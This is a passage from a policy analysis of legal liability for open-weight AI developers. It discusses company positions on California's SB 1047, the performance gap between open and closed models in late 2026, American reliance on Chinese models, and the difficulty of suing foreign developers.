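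Insurance could help smaller developers by replacing an unpredictable loss with a fixed premium. But the risk of misuse is hard to insure, as Ramakrishnan argues, and open release probably makes it harder, because the insurer cannot ask for records of use or require the developer to suspend dangerous customers. A single flaw in a popular model could also lead to claims from many places at once. There is little public evidence on what insurers charge open-weight developers, so it is hard to tell whether coverage is unavailable or just expensive.

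Exempting small developers does not protect small companies that build on larger developers' models. Bloomberg Law reported that the startups' greatest fear was that Meta would close its models to reduce its liability. A startup that had built its product on Llama would then have had to find another model, even though the law placed no duties on the startup. This is the most persuasive version of the entrenchment argument.

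### Which companies supported or opposed SB 1047

Most of the large companies that sell closed models did not support SB 1047, which may suggest that the bill did not plainly favor such models.

| Company | Main models in 2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | Opposed |
| Google | Mostly closed | Opposed |
| Meta | Open-weight | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Closed | Criticized an early version, then said that the benefits of the amended bill likely outweighed its costs |
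| Microsoft | Sold access to OpenAI's closed models | Neither endorsed nor formally opposed it |

Meta's position best fits the theory that this liability favors companies with closed models. A Meta executive complained to Senator Wiener about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic's late and qualified approval fits the theory loosely, but its stated reasons concerned transparency and investment in reducing risk.

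OpenAI and Google both objected to California's SB 1047, which counts against the claim that this liability favors companies with closed models. Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI instead and predicted that companies would leave the state. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, Zvi Mowshowitz invited people to retract their claims that the bill would give OpenAI and other large companies a permanent monopoly.

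His challenge is a good answer to the suspicion that these companies wanted the bill in order to hurt their rivals. Sharon Goldman traces that suspicion partly to 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI. But a company can oppose a law that hurts its rivals more than itself. If SB 1047 had cost a closed developer $20 million a year and an open-weight rival $60 million, the closed developer would have lost money unless it gained at least $20 million a year in profit from the rival's customers. The companies were also reacting to the whole bill, including its audits and reporting duties, so their positions are weak evidence of how liability for modified copies would affect them.

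The bill's critics also had interests at stake. One of them, a16z, predicted that the bill would favor closed models, and it described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Its prediction was therefore not neutral, although that does not make its arguments wrong.

### Competition in late 2026

Companies with closed models still have a small lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of test scores. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best closed model available to the public, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the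 true gaps could be larger.

Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the same group's Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Open models are also cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on another index and cost 60 percent as much.

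American companies use these models heavily, and many of the models are Chinese, the two chairmen concluded in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The report followed a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, the news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It thought one of them could take six months to replace, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

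The chairmen found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. Amazon published Ergo's weights eleven days after their report. This may narrow the gap, although Ergo still trails Kimi.

This evidence weakens the last step of the entrenchment argument. If liability led American companies to stop publishing weights, many of their customers could switch to a Chinese open model instead of a closed American one. Customers might still prefer a closed model for work where Chinese software is unwelcome. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. American companies with closed models would gain most if new liability and such restrictions took effect together, because customers doing that work would have few open models left.

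The supply of Chinese open models may not last either. The chairmen write that Chinese developers are losing heavily and relying on state support, that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that people have predicted a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, yet the open releases have continued.

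None of these figures measures the effect of liability, because no American law imposing this kind of liability on original developers has taken effect. Ordinary negligence law already applies, but too few cases over modified models have been litigated to show how developers would respond to large judgments. The market is competitive without an exemption for open releases, which suggests that open developers do not need one now, but not that they could withstand strict liability. Chinese subsidies, American export controls and chip prices also affect who publishes weights, so if American releases fell after a liability law passed, it would be hard to tell whether the law was the cause.

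### Developers beyond the reach of American courts

An American court can usually hear a claim against a foreign company only if the company has deliberately done business where the victim sues or has otherwise aimed its conduct there. Posting free files that anyone in the world can download is a weak connection. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. A Chinese company has a stronger connection if it sells Americans access to its model through its own service or negotiates a license with a large American customer. Developers may therefore become easier to sue as they begin to charge for their models.

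A victim who wins a lawsuit must still collect the money. A developer with no bank account, office or important customers in the United States can ignore an American judgment unless a court in its own country enforces it.

The victim may not know whom to sue. IANS reported that Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials," a list of the models inside a product, which would help buyers and victims. It would not help against criminals, because they do not publish such lists.

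State laws face a further obstacle. a16z argued that SB 1047 would unconstitutionally burden commerce between states. A federal statute would avoid that dispute, but it would not make judgments easier to collect in China.

If American liability reaches only American developers, it puts them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors that publish similar models. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by holding American companies liable for flaws in the foreign models they use, as the AI LEAD Act would when the developer is out of reach. Qwen would then no longer look cheaper to Airbnb merely because nobody could sue Alibaba. But in the stripped-safeguard case, the attacker may download a Chinese model with no American company in between, so the power company could sue only the attacker.

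The House chairmen cite public reports that someone recently breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea using an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Liability for American developers would not have helped those banks, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

Congress could exempt American open-weight developers too. That would put them on equal terms with their Chinese competitors, but it would leave the victims of American models without compensation. Negligence law already deals with part of the problem. When Amazon published Ergo, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher overall. If Ergo's dangerous abilities are also no greater than those of earlier open models, Amazon can argue that publishing it added little risk. The "boiling frog" problem is a reason to examine that argument carefully,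 but where it is sound, an American company that publishes a model behind the Chinese leaders faces less risk of negligence liability than the entrenchment argument implies.
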